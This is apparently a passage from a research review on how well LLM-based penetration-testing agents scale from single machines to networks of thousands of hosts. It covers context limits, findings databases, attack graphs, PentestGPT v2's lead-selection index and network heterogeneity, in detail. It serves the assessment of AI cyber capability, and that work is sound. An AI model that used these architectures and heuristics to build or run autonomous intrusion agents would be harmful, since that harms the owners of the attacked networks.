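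*General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions whose answers depended on short facts hidden in longer text. Both models lost accuracy as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they used evidence near the middle least.

An attacking agent also needs to track state, and the results on this are worse. In one of Yen and colleagues' tests, the model reads a long list of swaps between cups on 100 tables, then has to give the final positions of three balls on one table. Given time, a person with pen and paper could do this without a mistake. In another test, which is closer to an agent's work, the model reads a log of commands from several parallel projects and has to write a valid next command for one of them.

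Yen and colleagues report average state-tracking scores as standard deviations above or below the mean for all the models and lengths they tested. As length increased from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 to 1.28, Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.04 to 0.82 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2.04 to 0.52. All three still did much better at 128,000 tokens than simple guessing strategies, which scored −0.40. At 512,000 tokens, however, the commercial models were often no better than guessing on three of the six state-tracking tasks.

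These tests are harder than an agent's work in two ways. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tasks with code, but a hacking agent can run a program to keep count. An attacker's record is also simpler to track than shuffled cups, because attackers rarely lose access they have gained and most new entries just add to the list.

Yen and colleagues found some evidence on that second point in a test where models track piles of coins. Four models did better when most steps added or removed a coin than when most steps swapped two piles. But the advantage disappeared by 128,000 tokens, where both versions scored below the guessing strategy. Also, some entries in an attacker's record do change, for example when a connection drops.

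To answer many of its questions, an agent must combine entries from across its record. For example, to work out which of 40 passwords it has not yet tried on a server, it has to find every earlier attempt. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tested this ability with OOLONG-synth, a benchmark of questions about totals and comparisons across long documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a million-token window and received each document whole, but on documents longer than 40,000 tokens it did no better than a much smaller model trained to divide the work among agents that each saw at most 8,000 tokens.

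*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar limit when it tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model that answers simple questions well at a given length may therefore still do poorly on difficult ones.

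Long contexts don't always cause errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gave a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of filler, or 88% of the window the test allowed. The model's error rate varied by no more than four percentage points.

The kind of filler may partly explain why Deng and colleagues got a different result. The arithmetic test used ordinary prose without digits, which is easy to tell apart from a sum. Deng and colleagues used real tool output, which tends to be full of addresses, account names and passwords much like the ones the task called for. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, large networks are an unfavourable case, since most of the context would be thousands of host entries that look nearly alike.

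Recent models often do worse when they receive a long text all at once than when they can choose which parts to read. Belcak and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven benchmarks, providing the text as files for selective reading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 percentage points higher when it read selectively. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher, but some of the texts were longer than its context window, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

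Deng and colleagues' exact percentages are therefore out of date, and the best current models have largely overcome the decline when looking up a single fact. On tasks that combine or update many entries, accuracy still falls as the text grows, sometimes well before the window is full. Models released since these tests may perform better.

### Would a million tokens be enough?

Deng and colleagues expect the size of the context window to matter less over time. They consider context capacity a temporary limit that improves with each generation of models, whereas the difficulty of managing state comes from the structure of the task and will persist. In their view, features that earlier agents used to save space are losing their value. Their evidence comes from running five agents on 104 web security tasks. The agents completed between 27% and 39% of the tasks with GPT-4o and between 40% and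 49% with GPT-5, so the choice of agent made less difference with the better model. But GPT-5 is better at many things besides handling long text, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these improvements.

A million-token context window is usually large enough for small ranges. The 54,000-token MHBench log would take up about 5% of it, and 12 phases of 28,000 tokens each would take up about a third. Token limits can still matter on a very small network. Deng and colleagues' agent took over four of GOAD's five hosts and identified the attack needed for the last one, but failed to carry it out because of what they call token constraints.

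Even a tidy inventory of an 8,000-host network would take 2.4 million tokens, more than any context window on Belcak and colleagues' list can hold. If models work reliably only up to 40% of the window, as in the 2024 study, a million-token model could handle about 1,300 hosts at once, and the full inventory would need a window of 6 million tokens.

Long contexts are also expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of generating text with three open-weight models on rented hardware. Each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. An attacker with a large budget could afford this.

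The claim about state management has better support. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compared 13 specialised hacking agents and two general coding agents on web challenges, and found that memory management was a key factor in their performance. In long attacks, success depended on whether the agent wrote down the critical facts, kept them and used them in later decisions. In some of the more complex agents, poor memory management made results worse.

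A larger context window does not keep the findings up to date, and it can add to that work because old entries remain alongside the ones that replaced them. If an administrator resets a password halfway through an attack, the context contains both the old and new passwords, and the model has to work out which is current.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) notes that lost context was the most frequent cause of failure in the original trials of PentestGPT. It concludes from its own comparison of agents that the main obstacle in long attacks may now be planning rather than memory. This seems plausible for single machines and small ranges, where a modern window can hold most of what an agent finds. On a network whose inventory alone exceeds the window, an agent would have to overcome both obstacles.

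## Does storing findings outside the context solve the problem?

An agent can keep its findings in files or a database, which can hold an inventory of 8,000 hosts whatever the size of the context window. The model still needs the relevant part of that inventory in its context when it uses it, and researchers have tried several ways of getting it there. Some systems give the detailed work to sub-agents, which pass short summaries to a main agent. Others let the model query a database of hosts and credentials, or keep a graph that links each known fact to the steps it makes possible.

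### Short summaries

Noumi and colleagues recommend giving each phase of a job its own short-lived agent. This agent reads the raw tool output, saves the evidence to a store and returns a summary with a fixed format and a size limit. The main agent reads only the summaries. If a summary takes 1,500 tokens instead of the phase's full 28,000, the same context window holds about nineteen times as many phases, whereas doubling the window would only double the number. In their example, with 188,000 tokens free, the main agent can keep 125 phases in view instead of six.

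On a large network, though, a summary that short leaves out nearly everything. A subnet of 670 hosts would get about two tokens per host, so the sub-agent could name only the few hosts it considered important, before anyone knew which ones the attack would need. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in VulnBot, a system whose agents share plain-text notes. VulnBot had to find a "flag", a string that proves an attacker has solved a challenge. The flag appeared in the middle of a long list of settings, but the model's summary recorded only that it had collected the settings. In Noumi and colleagues' design, the full text would still be in the store, but the main agent would have no reason to look at it again.

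More detail disappears when an agent summarises its own summaries. This happens when a single phase is too big for the context window and the agent must read it in batches, carrying a summary forward from each batch to the next. If every rewrite keeps a fraction *λ* of the details, a fraction *λ*ᵐ⁻¹ of the first batch's details remains by batch *m*. Noumi and colleagues consider 85% a generous value for *λ*, at which only about half of the first batch's details remain by the fifth batch.

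The formula gives very different results for different context windows when applied to the 2.4-million-token inventory of 8,000 hosts. Noumi and colleagues advise filling at most half the window with each batch, to leave room for reasoning. With a 200,000-token window, the inventory would take 28 batches, and about 1% of the first batch's details would reach the last. With a million-token window, it would take five batches, and about half of those details would reach the last. These figures are predictions from an assumed rate of loss, and real summaries probably keep passwords better than port numbers.

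Noumi and colleagues therefore advise against relying on summaries to preserve any fact needed until the end of the job. The agent should save such facts in the store and re-read them word for word with every batch. They also found that a sub-agent sometimes finishes without writing its results, and the next stage can treat the missing file as a clean result. On a network, a subnet that nobody had scanned would look like an empty one. Their fix is a few lines of ordinary code that check for the missing file and record the gap.

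### A database the model can query

Incalmo, the system that Singer and colleagues built, keeps its findings in a database and uses the language model only for planning. The model chooses among five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another host, gaining higher privileges, searching a host for information and copying data out. It writes its plan as short Python functions, so one function can look up every known external subnet and scan each in turn. Ordinary programs, called task agents, then carry out the tasks with standard security tools.

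Three services support the planner and the task agents. The first reads the output of every task and updates the database, which the model can query to find out, for example, what services a host runs. Most raw tool output never enters the model's context. The second service combines the known hosts, flaws and connections into an attack graph and lists possible routes to a target. The third maintains connections to captured hosts, so the agent doesn't have to break in again for each action.

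The researchers compared Incalmo with ExpertPromptShell, the best of the existing systems they had tried, on all 40 MHBench networks. ExpertPromptShell gives the model a command line and a prompt that a security expert helped write. Each system used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and had five trials per network. A critical asset is a host or set of data that the attack is meant to reach.

| Result, in networks out of 40 | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
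|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one critical asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the critical assets, over five trials | 21 | 0 |
| All critical assets, over five trials | 9 | 0 |

The 37 networks are the most quoted result, but a network counts if Incalmo captured just one asset in one trial. The last two rows combine the assets from all five trials, so Incalmo may have captured every asset in a single trial on fewer than nine networks. None of the networks had active defences. Anthropic, which worked with Carnegie Mellon University on the research, also cautioned in 2025 that some of Incalmo's tools had been made with these test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would need new ones.

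### How much of the gain came from the records?

Singer and colleagues tested which parts of Incalmo mattered by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure the effect. They tested ten models on ten of the networks. The complete system succeeded on 6 to 9 of the ten networks, depending on the model.

One ablation replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file, but still let the model query the database and the attack graph. No model succeeded on any network with this version. In another ablation, the model kept the five tasks but could not query the database or the attack graph, and it succeeded on 1 to 5 fewer networks than with the complete system.

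Good records were therefore useless to these models without a reliable way to carry out each step, and record-keeping accounted for only part of Incalmo's gain. The second ablation probably understates how much record-keeping contributed, because the task agents could still use the database and the attack graph. The ablation measures only what the model lost by being unable to consult them itself.

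Judging by its logs, poor records also appear to have been only one of ExpertPromptShell's several problems. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its commands were unrelated to any step the attack required. It used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. A database might have prevented some of the irrelevant work, but it would not have corrected a badly written exploit.

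Singer and colleagues also replaced the task agents with language models on three networks. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three when it handled all five tasks as well as the planning, but succeeded on all three when the only task it took over was moving between hosts. The researchers found it promising at every task except searching a captured host for information. The output of that search can be very long and much of it irrelevant, but it often contains the credentials an attacker needs next.

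PentestGPT v2, the agent that Deng and colleagues tested on GOAD, has a similar database that stores hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a time and a link to the step that produced it. Before each decision, the software gives the model the steps that led to the current position, the stored facts about the current target and short summaries of the other routes the agent has explored. Once the context is 40% full, the software starts to compress less relevant material. Above 70%, it removes older steps but keeps the findings.

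Deng and colleagues measured the value of this memory by adding the agent's parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2.

| Configuration | Web tasks solved | Single machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With specialised tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Adding memory raised the agent's score on the web tasks by eight percentage points and let it compromise one more standalone machine and one more GOAD host. Deng and colleagues attribute the extra host to credentials that the agent still had when it needed them. They added memory last, after better tools and planning, so the table doesn't show how much memory would have helped without those improvements.

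A gain of this size fits what they saw in 200 failed attempts by five earlier systems. In 18% of the failures, the agent had lost something it had already found, typically a credential. Most of the others came from missing tools, wrong commands or poor choices about what to try. A database can't fix any of these problems.

### Linking facts to planned steps

A database of hosts and passwords does not record why the agent wanted them. Wang and colleagues' system, Intentest, records these reasons by storing facts and intents in a graph. A fact is something the agent has confirmed, such as a working login, and an intent is a step it plans to take because of one or more facts. The system accepts an intent only if it is based on facts already in the graph, and it adds a new fact only after an action has confirmed it. This should keep out most of the invented findings that can mislead an agent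 working from its context alone.

Several agents also coordinate through the graph. Each one claims an intent before working on it, so the others can see that it is taken. If the step takes more than three minutes, the agent has another 90 seconds to stop probing and save what it has learned.

Wang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other systems, all using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on web challenges from hacking competitions. Intentest solved 88.2% of the challenges, and VulnBot, the best of the others, solved 44.1%. On the hard challenges, the figures were 75% and 25%. Many of these required the agent to combine a small fact from early in the attack with something it learned much later.

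One part of Intentest compares the current graph with patterns from past attack reports and suggests what to try next. The system solved the same challenges when the researchers switched this part off, but with it on, the system needed about 33% fewer rounds on the medium challenges it solved and 48% fewer on the hard ones.

They could not switch off the graph itself because the rest of the system depends on it, so their case for the graph rests largely on the comparison with VulnBot, which also uses different tools and divides the work differently. VulnBot's logs do contain the kind of mistakes a graph should prevent. It sometimes mistook its own machine for the target and searched it for the flag, and it repeated stages it had already completed.

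These results come from single web applications or small groups of machines, where the graph stays small. Wang and colleagues have not measured how well the graph works on a large network. Intentest also treats facts as permanent. That is reasonable for a challenge of at most 40 rounds, but on a working network the agent would need a way to mark facts as out of date.

### Records that the model does not use

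Incalmo's planner often stopped too early even though it had the information to continue. In some trials, it reached one critical asset and then ended the attack. In many, querying the attack graph would have shown further routes, but the model never did so. Singer and colleagues suspect that models have seen few examples of this kind of work in training. Stopping early helps explain why Incalmo reached at least one asset on 37 networks but every asset on only nine.

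Another failure occurred in one trial of Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model. It compromised all 15 of a network's external web servers, then spent 35 minutes compromising them again, even though the database already listed them as captured. Ordinary code could have prevented this by rejecting any request to attack a host the agent already controlled.

Incalmo failed completely only on the three networks that required scans from more than one place. It had to scan from outside to find a vulnerable web server, then from inside to find a vulnerable database management server, but the model did not seem to account for the possibility that the second scan could return something new. Singer and colleagues suggest adding firewall boundaries to the attack graph so that it shows which hosts can be reached from where.

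This problem would come up more often on a large network, where there are many more positions to scan from. A database that lists only the hosts found so far doesn't show whether an unlisted host is absent or hidden from the places the agent has tried. A record of which subnets the agent has scanned from which others would show the gaps. For 12 subnets it would have 144 entries, compared with millions of tokens for a full inventory.

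Jiang and colleagues found that giving agents a correct map of the network in advance made only a modest difference to their success on RangeBench. When the agents were also told the target services, their known flaws and the necessary credentials, all four models did much better. But these networks have at most about 50 visible hosts, so mapping them takes little work. A map of 8,000 hosts would save an agent far more effort.

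*Big Enough to Break Out* tested extra memory directly on two versions of PentestGPT. The newer version runs on its own and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It already saves every finding in a database, but its planner sees only a small selection at each step, including the open tasks, four recently closed ones and six recent observations. The researchers added notes on everything the agent had already examined, and the planner could consult them before ordering more reconnaissance.

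The agent took over all three test machines in every trial, with or without the notes. It also never repeated a task with the same objective, so there was no forgetting for the notes to prevent.

The extra memory also had drawbacks. On the easiest machine, the planner wrote about 18% more text per decision. In the older version of PentestGPT, the model had to write the notes itself, and its reasoning time rose from 99 to 287 seconds per cycle. While setting up the experiment, the researchers saw the agent that carries out tasks spend so many turns reading the notes that it ended one step short of full control of a machine. They then allowed only the planner to read the notes.

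They also tested the newer Claude Opus 5 on a harder machine, without the extra notes. All three runs used all 60 allowed decisions without gaining access. The agent spent almost all of each run on enumeration and testing, and in two runs it never attempted exploitation. Again, it never repeated a task with the same objective. It kept returning to the same two services with slightly different questions, which looks more like a failure to commit to an attack than a failure of memory.

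However, these were single machines. On a network of thousands, an attacker that sees only a few recent observations would soon lose important findings, and the notes might then be worth the overhead. The researchers recognise that the tasks on their three main test machines were too short to show this.

### Do newer models still need a custom layer?

Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon first tested Incalmo on ten networks. Without it, the models' only success was a single file that Sonnet 3.5 copied from a simple chain of hosts. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more.

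Anthropic repeated the comparison in January 2026 with Sonnet 4.5, giving it only a command line and widely available security tools. On the Equifax replica, Sonnet 3.5 had searched its own machine under these conditions and given up without scanning the target. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw in the web server from memory, wrote a working exploit and completed the attack in 2 of 5 trials. But without the specialised toolkit, it still made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 ranges Anthropic tested.

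The Equifax replica is also an easy test of record-keeping because it has only one file of credentials. Sonnet 4.5's success there mainly shows that it could now do the work of Incalmo's task agents, at least sometimes.

Stronger models have since come out. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports success rates of 41% to 100% for agents on undefended ranges, including eight MHBench scenarios of 2 to 30 hosts. The choice of model mattered most, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the other models on every platform. The MHBench scenarios are mostly smaller than the networks in Singer and colleagues' study, so the results don't show whether Opus 4.6 could succeed on the five ranges where Sonnet 4.5 failed.

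Longer runs also help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, including the 32-step corporate network. Each doubling of the computing budget brought a roughly similar improvement, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. But longer runs also produce more text for the agent to keep track of, so even a very capable model needs a way to save and retrieve its findings.

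Storing findings outside the context could be much simpler than Incalmo, since a model with a command line can write its own notes to a file. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a more structured record can still help. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on the same DeepSeek model as Intentest. Claude Code solved 41.2% of the web challenges, less than half of Intentest's overall rate, and none of the hard ones.

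Newer models have reduced the need for the part of Incalmo that carries out attacks, because they can increasingly write and run exploits themselves. The database will probably remain useful for longer on large networks, because a full inventory is bigger than the context window, and getting better at attacking single machines doesn't change that.

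## How do agents choose which machines to pursue?

Even with good records, an agent has to choose between looking wider, by scanning more hosts and services, and going deeper, by trying to break into a host it has already found. Scanning alone never gets it in, but going deep too soon can use up its whole budget on a host that gets it no further. According to Deng and colleagues, human testers start wide, go deep on whatever looks promising, and keep revising that choice as they learn more.

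*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) treats the choice of machines as a budgeting problem. The attacker has a list of hosts that appear vulnerable, but some are honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract intruders. The attacker tries to take over as many real machines as possible before its budget runs out, and it can either keep using that budget on the current host or move on to another.

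### False leads in a large network

A false lead is a host that looks open to attack but isn't, such as a server that shows an old version number even though its administrators have fixed the flaw. If 1% of hosts are false leads, most networks of 40 hosts have none, while a network of 8,000 has about 80.

Suppose the large network also has exactly one real way in, and the agent tries its leads in random order. It will try an average of 40 false leads before it reaches the real one, and the number of steps this takes depends on how soon it gives up on each. On 13 single machines, Deng and colleagues found that the original PentestGPT followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before switching, while PentestGPT v2 switched after 5.1. At those rates, 40 false leads would take the original about 500 steps and v2 about 200. For comparison, v2's median run against all of GOAD took 234 calls to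 the model.

Larger networks also have more real weaknesses, which helps the attacker. But even counting all 49 weaknesses that the professionals found at the university, 80 false leads would make up 62% of all leads. On a range, real weaknesses usually outnumber false leads. One of the generated MHBench networks has 41 hosts and seven goals, with a planted path to each goal, so an agent there gets little practice at rejecting leads.

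Language models also tend to settle on an option early. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested this with a standard problem in which a player repeatedly picks from a set of options with unknown rewards. Gemma2 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, tried almost 90% of the options when there were 10, but only 60% when there were 20. Doubling the number of options raised the number it tried from about 9 to 12.

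That model is old, and the options in such a test have no meaning, whereas real hosts have names and services that hint at their purpose. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models help with large sets of meaningful options by suggesting good candidates to try. But the same models were worse than simple linear regression at using past results to work out which option was best. If this applies to hacking, a model may be more useful for suggesting hosts to pursue than for deciding when to give up on one.

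### How often agents choose badly

Between 47% and 90% of ExpertPromptShell's tasks were irrelevant to the attack. Singer and colleagues compared the system's logs with a minimal list of commands that completes the attack. They marked a task as irrelevant if its command and host were not on the list, then checked by hand for valid alternatives. The irrelevant tasks included guessing passwords and attacking services that had no exploitable flaw. Another system, CAI, ran nine commands to find the external web servers, tried three unrelated exploits without looking for a flaw, and gave up.

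These percentages come from only two networks, the 50-host Equifax replica and a chain of 25 hosts. Singer and colleagues selected these networks because ExpertPromptShell had done best on them, so it may have chosen targets less well on others.

However, the measure depends on hindsight, because an attacker without the solution has to check some hosts that turn out to be useless. Even Incalmo's successful attack on the Equifax replica began with a web server that led nowhere. A sensible agent would also score worse on a larger network, because extra hosts give it more to check without making the reference solution longer.

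The figures also come from older models, the newest being Sonnet 4. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that could sustain an attack on the MHBench networks in 60-minute sessions. A model that can do this probably wastes less effort, though the study measured attack results, not the relevance of each task.

Deng and colleagues studied why five earlier systems failed. Two researchers independently classified 40 failed runs from each system, then settled their disagreements.

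| Cause of failure | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| Imbalance between exploring and exploiting | 12% |
| Failing to join steps into a chain | 12% |

The first two causes make up 42% of the total and are capability gaps, where the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out. The other 58% are failures of planning or state tracking. In those runs, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed and had often used them successfully earlier.

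Only 28% of the failures were directly about choosing what to pursue, and these were of two opposite kinds. Agents that committed too early missed easier ways in, while agents that explored too much kept gathering information and never attacked. Telling agents to explore more would help the first group and harm the second. Lin and colleagues also saw agents on the university's live network move on too early.

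Planning mattered more in longer attacks. Better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but only 21% on GOAD, where an attack takes 5 to 10 steps. This finding concerns the length of an attack, which can be short even in a network with thousands of hosts.

Two other studies deliberately added clutter. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) mixed vulnerable hosts with fully patched ones that ran common software such as WordPress. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.41 on single vulnerable hosts and 0.26 on groups of hosts, and the researchers concluded that harmless hosts "severely" degrade targeting. But their main example is a flaw that several models could exploit in isolation and none could exploit in a network where, by their definition, every host is vulnerable. This example shows that having several targets at once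 can hurt an agent's performance, but it does not isolate the effect of harmless hosts.

In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on one host at a time, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. They ran each agent with four models. VulnBot gained control of 5% of the hosts with at most one harmless service and 1.5% of those with five or seven. TermiAgent, the researchers' own system, gained control of 43% of the hosts with no harmless services and 54% of those with seven. The increase is probably due to which hosts they sampled, but adding harmless services clearly did not hurt TermiAgent as it hurt VulnBot.

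TermiAgent gives the model only the parts of its record that are relevant to the current step. When Mai and colleagues supplied the whole record instead, the agent, using one of the models, failed to take over 79 of the 118 hosts it had taken over before. The largest group of these 79 hosts had seven harmless services. An overloaded context therefore seems to cause at least some bad choices.

TermiAgent also has 1,378 exploits packaged and ready to run, so it can test a lead quickly. On the hosts that both agents took over, it needed an average of 12 minutes and VulnBot needed 63. A faster agent loses less time when it chooses the wrong lead, which could matter more on a large network than choosing well. But choosing among eight services is a much smaller problem than choosing among thousands of hosts.

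### A difficulty index

Deng and colleagues argue that the planning failures share one cause, which is that agents cannot tell a workable lead from a hopeless one while they are pursuing it. PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a Task Difficulty Index (TDI) for each lead, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest:

TDI = 0.3 × *H* + 0.3 × (1 − *E*) + 0.2 × *C* + 0.2 × (1 − *S*)

- *H* is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled so that the shortest current lead gets 0 and the longest gets 1. In a pilot on 50 GOAD runs, the estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the leads fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.
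- *E* is the average strength of the evidence along the path. An identified service scores 0.3, a version with a known flaw 0.5, a confirmed flaw with a public exploit 0.8 and a working login 1.
- *C* is the share of the context window in use, which the researchers included because models tend to lose track of earlier findings as the window fills.
- *S* is the success rate on this path so far, smoothed so that one early failure does not reduce it to zero.

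The agent attacks if the TDI is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. Between the two thresholds, the model decides which to do based on the scores. If the TDI is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the lead, but it reconsiders if it later finds credentials that might fit.

A lead with *H* = 0.2, *E* = 0.8, *C* = 0.3 and *S* = 0.5 has a TDI of 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.28, so the agent attacks. If the context window fills to 80%, the third term rises to 0.16 and the TDI to 0.38. The agent no longer attacks automatically, although nothing about the host has changed. On a large network, most of the added text would concern other hosts, so network size could delay an attack on a good lead. PentestGPT v2 limits this effect by compressing its context as the window fills.

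The TDI changed how the agent searched. On the 13 single machines, v2 explored an average of 7.8 paths per machine, while the original PentestGPT explored 3.2. Their backtracking rates were 34% and 8%, respectively. On one machine, both versions obtained scrambled passwords from a database. The original failed 47 times to crack them and never tried anything else. In v2, repeated failures raised the TDI, and the agent found a way to log in without the password.

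The index can also make the agent give up too soon. Of the 13 machines, the only one v2 failed to take over ran a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the protocol as the way in, then abandoned it after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot distinguish a lead that is difficult but workable from one that needs a new idea.

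### What the index achieved

Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty assessment reduced planning and state failures from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability failures stayed the same. They give this result in their introduction but do not describe the experiment. The two rates no longer add up to 100%, so they cannot both be shares of the remaining failures. If they are shares of the original 200 failed runs, 62 of those runs would have succeeded with difficulty assessment. That would be a large improvement, but it is hard to say how far to trust it without knowing which systems and tasks the researchers used.

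The GOAD result is better documented. PentestGPT v2 took over the same four of the five hosts in all three trials, while competing systems took over at most two. The index accounts for only part of this lead. In the component tests described earlier, the index and its search method together added one host, and memory added another.

The index and search method also improved results on single machines and web challenges, so their benefit is probably real. In a live competition on the training platform Hack The Box, v2 gained control of 10 of the 13 newly released machines with no published solutions. This is good evidence that the complete agent can handle unfamiliar machines one at a time.

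### From five hosts to thousands

Deng and colleagues set the weights and thresholds using 30 runs on retired single machines, with GPT-4o as the model. The exact weights seem to matter little, since the agent completed 73.8% of subtasks with the chosen weights and 71.2% with four equal weights.

The rule for dropping leads is more likely to need changing. When the agent dropped leads with a TDI above 0.7 after two attempts, it wrongly abandoned 8.4% of its paths and wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones. When it waited for a TDI above 0.9 and three attempts, it wrongly abandoned only 1.2% but wasted 6.9 attempts. The researchers chose a setting between these. The best setting depends on how many leads are false, so giving up sooner would probably work better on a network with 80 false leads.

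The index also works poorly for false leads that look easy. If *H* is 0.2, the TDI cannot exceed 0.67, even with the weakest evidence, a full context window and nothing but failures. The agent drops a lead only when the TDI reaches 0.8, so this one stays on its list, although the agent can still turn to others. A large network could have dozens of such leads.

Honeypots are worse, because a convincing one also supplies strong evidence. The lead in the worked example would score 0.28 whether its flaw was real or a trap. Deng and colleagues recognise that their agent has little defence against honeypots.

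A separate formula determines which lead the agent turns to next:

score = promise + √2 × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*) − 0.5 × TDI

Promise is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the lead will work. *N* is the total number of actions the agent has taken, and *n* is the number it has spent on this lead. The middle term is a bonus for neglected leads. After 200 actions, it is 0.81 for a lead that has had 16 actions and 3.26 for a lead that has had one. Promise and TDI together can offset at most 1.5 of that gap, so the agent would choose the neglected lead however weak the evidence for it.

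With eight or so paths on a single machine, this bonus keeps the agent from getting stuck. If thousands of hosts each counted as a separate lead, the agent could use up its budget on initial checks. Grouping similar hosts into one lead would help, but it could hide the one exceptional host that the attack needs. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* warns that search trees like the one in v2 grow quickly as an attack gets wider and deeper, and take a lot of resources to manage on large targets.

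The rescaling of *H* may also work less well with many leads. For example, if the shortest lead needs 3 steps and the longest needs 10, a 6-step lead gets an *H* of 0.43, which adds 0.13 to its TDI. If a single lead needs 63 steps, the same 6-step lead gets an *H* of 0.05, which adds only 0.015. The agent would then barely distinguish between leads of 3 and 6 steps.

All of these problems have possible fixes, such as new thresholds, a smaller bonus or a different way of rescaling, but testing them would require a network with many more false leads than GOAD can provide. Other agents have had similarly limited testing. Tung and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had mostly used single hosts, flat networks, narrow tasks such as Active Directory alone, or simulations.

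Cost would be another obstacle. The median GOAD run cost $28.50 and took about three hours. At the same cost per host, a network of 8,000 hosts would cost $45,600. An agent could avoid examining most of them so closely, but only if it could tell early which ones to skip.

The index estimates how hard a lead is to pursue, but not how much the attacker would gain from it. This hardly matters on GOAD, because each of the five hosts counts equally towards the score. But in the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues mapped, a few accounts had administrator rights on very many machines. A printer with an easy flaw could score better on the index than a well-protected computer that one of those administrators uses every day. To choose well on such a network, an agent would also have to estimate how much further access each host could give it.

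## What does a mix of systems, vendors and patch levels change?

The number of hosts on a network doesn't predict an agent's workload well unless we also know how much the hosts differ in operating system, vendor, version, patch level and role. This variety is called heterogeneity. A patch level is the set of fixes that administrators have installed, so two copies of the same product can have different weaknesses. Suppose an agent needs 20 calls to its model to work out how to break into an unfamiliar kind of machine, and an ordinary program can then repeat the attack on identical machines without the model. The agent needs only 20 calls for a thousand identical machines, but 1,000 calls for fifty machines that are all different.

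### How far one weakness reaches

If a network's *N* hosts fall into *k* equal groups of identical hosts, and no two groups share a weakness, each weakness exposes *N*/*k* hosts. On a network of 8,000 hosts, that is all 8,000 with one group and 160 with 50.

More groups also give an attacker more chances to find a way in. If each group has an independent probability *p* of containing a weakness the agent can use, the chance that at least one of the *k* groups does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table assumes *p* is 5%.

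| Groups (*k*) | Hosts exposed by one weakness | Chance of at least one way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 5% |
| 3 | 2,667 | 14% |
| 10 | 800 | 40% |
| 50 | 160 | 92% |

The average number of exposed hosts is *p* × *N*, or 400, in every row. With one group, the attacker usually gets nothing but occasionally gets the whole network, while with 50 groups it almost always gets some hosts, though rarely many from the weaknesses alone. Variety therefore helps a defender whose main fear is losing everything at once, but hurts one who cannot tolerate a single intruder.

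In real networks, the groups of machines that share a weakness differ in size. In the CIDeX exercise network, a flaw in the Windows client machines could expose 30 of the 46 hosts, while a flaw in the network appliances could expose at most five. Which machines form a group also depends on the weakness. If administrators use the same password on Linux servers, Windows servers and printers, an attacker who finds that password can treat all of these machines as one group.

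### The argument about monoculture

Security specialists have argued about this effect for more than twenty years, at first mainly because of worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that most of the world's computers had become a monoculture, running the same software with the same flaws. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that the Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines protect an organisation against random faults, but not against an attack on a flaw that all the machines share. Geer and colleagues proposed using more than one kind of system.

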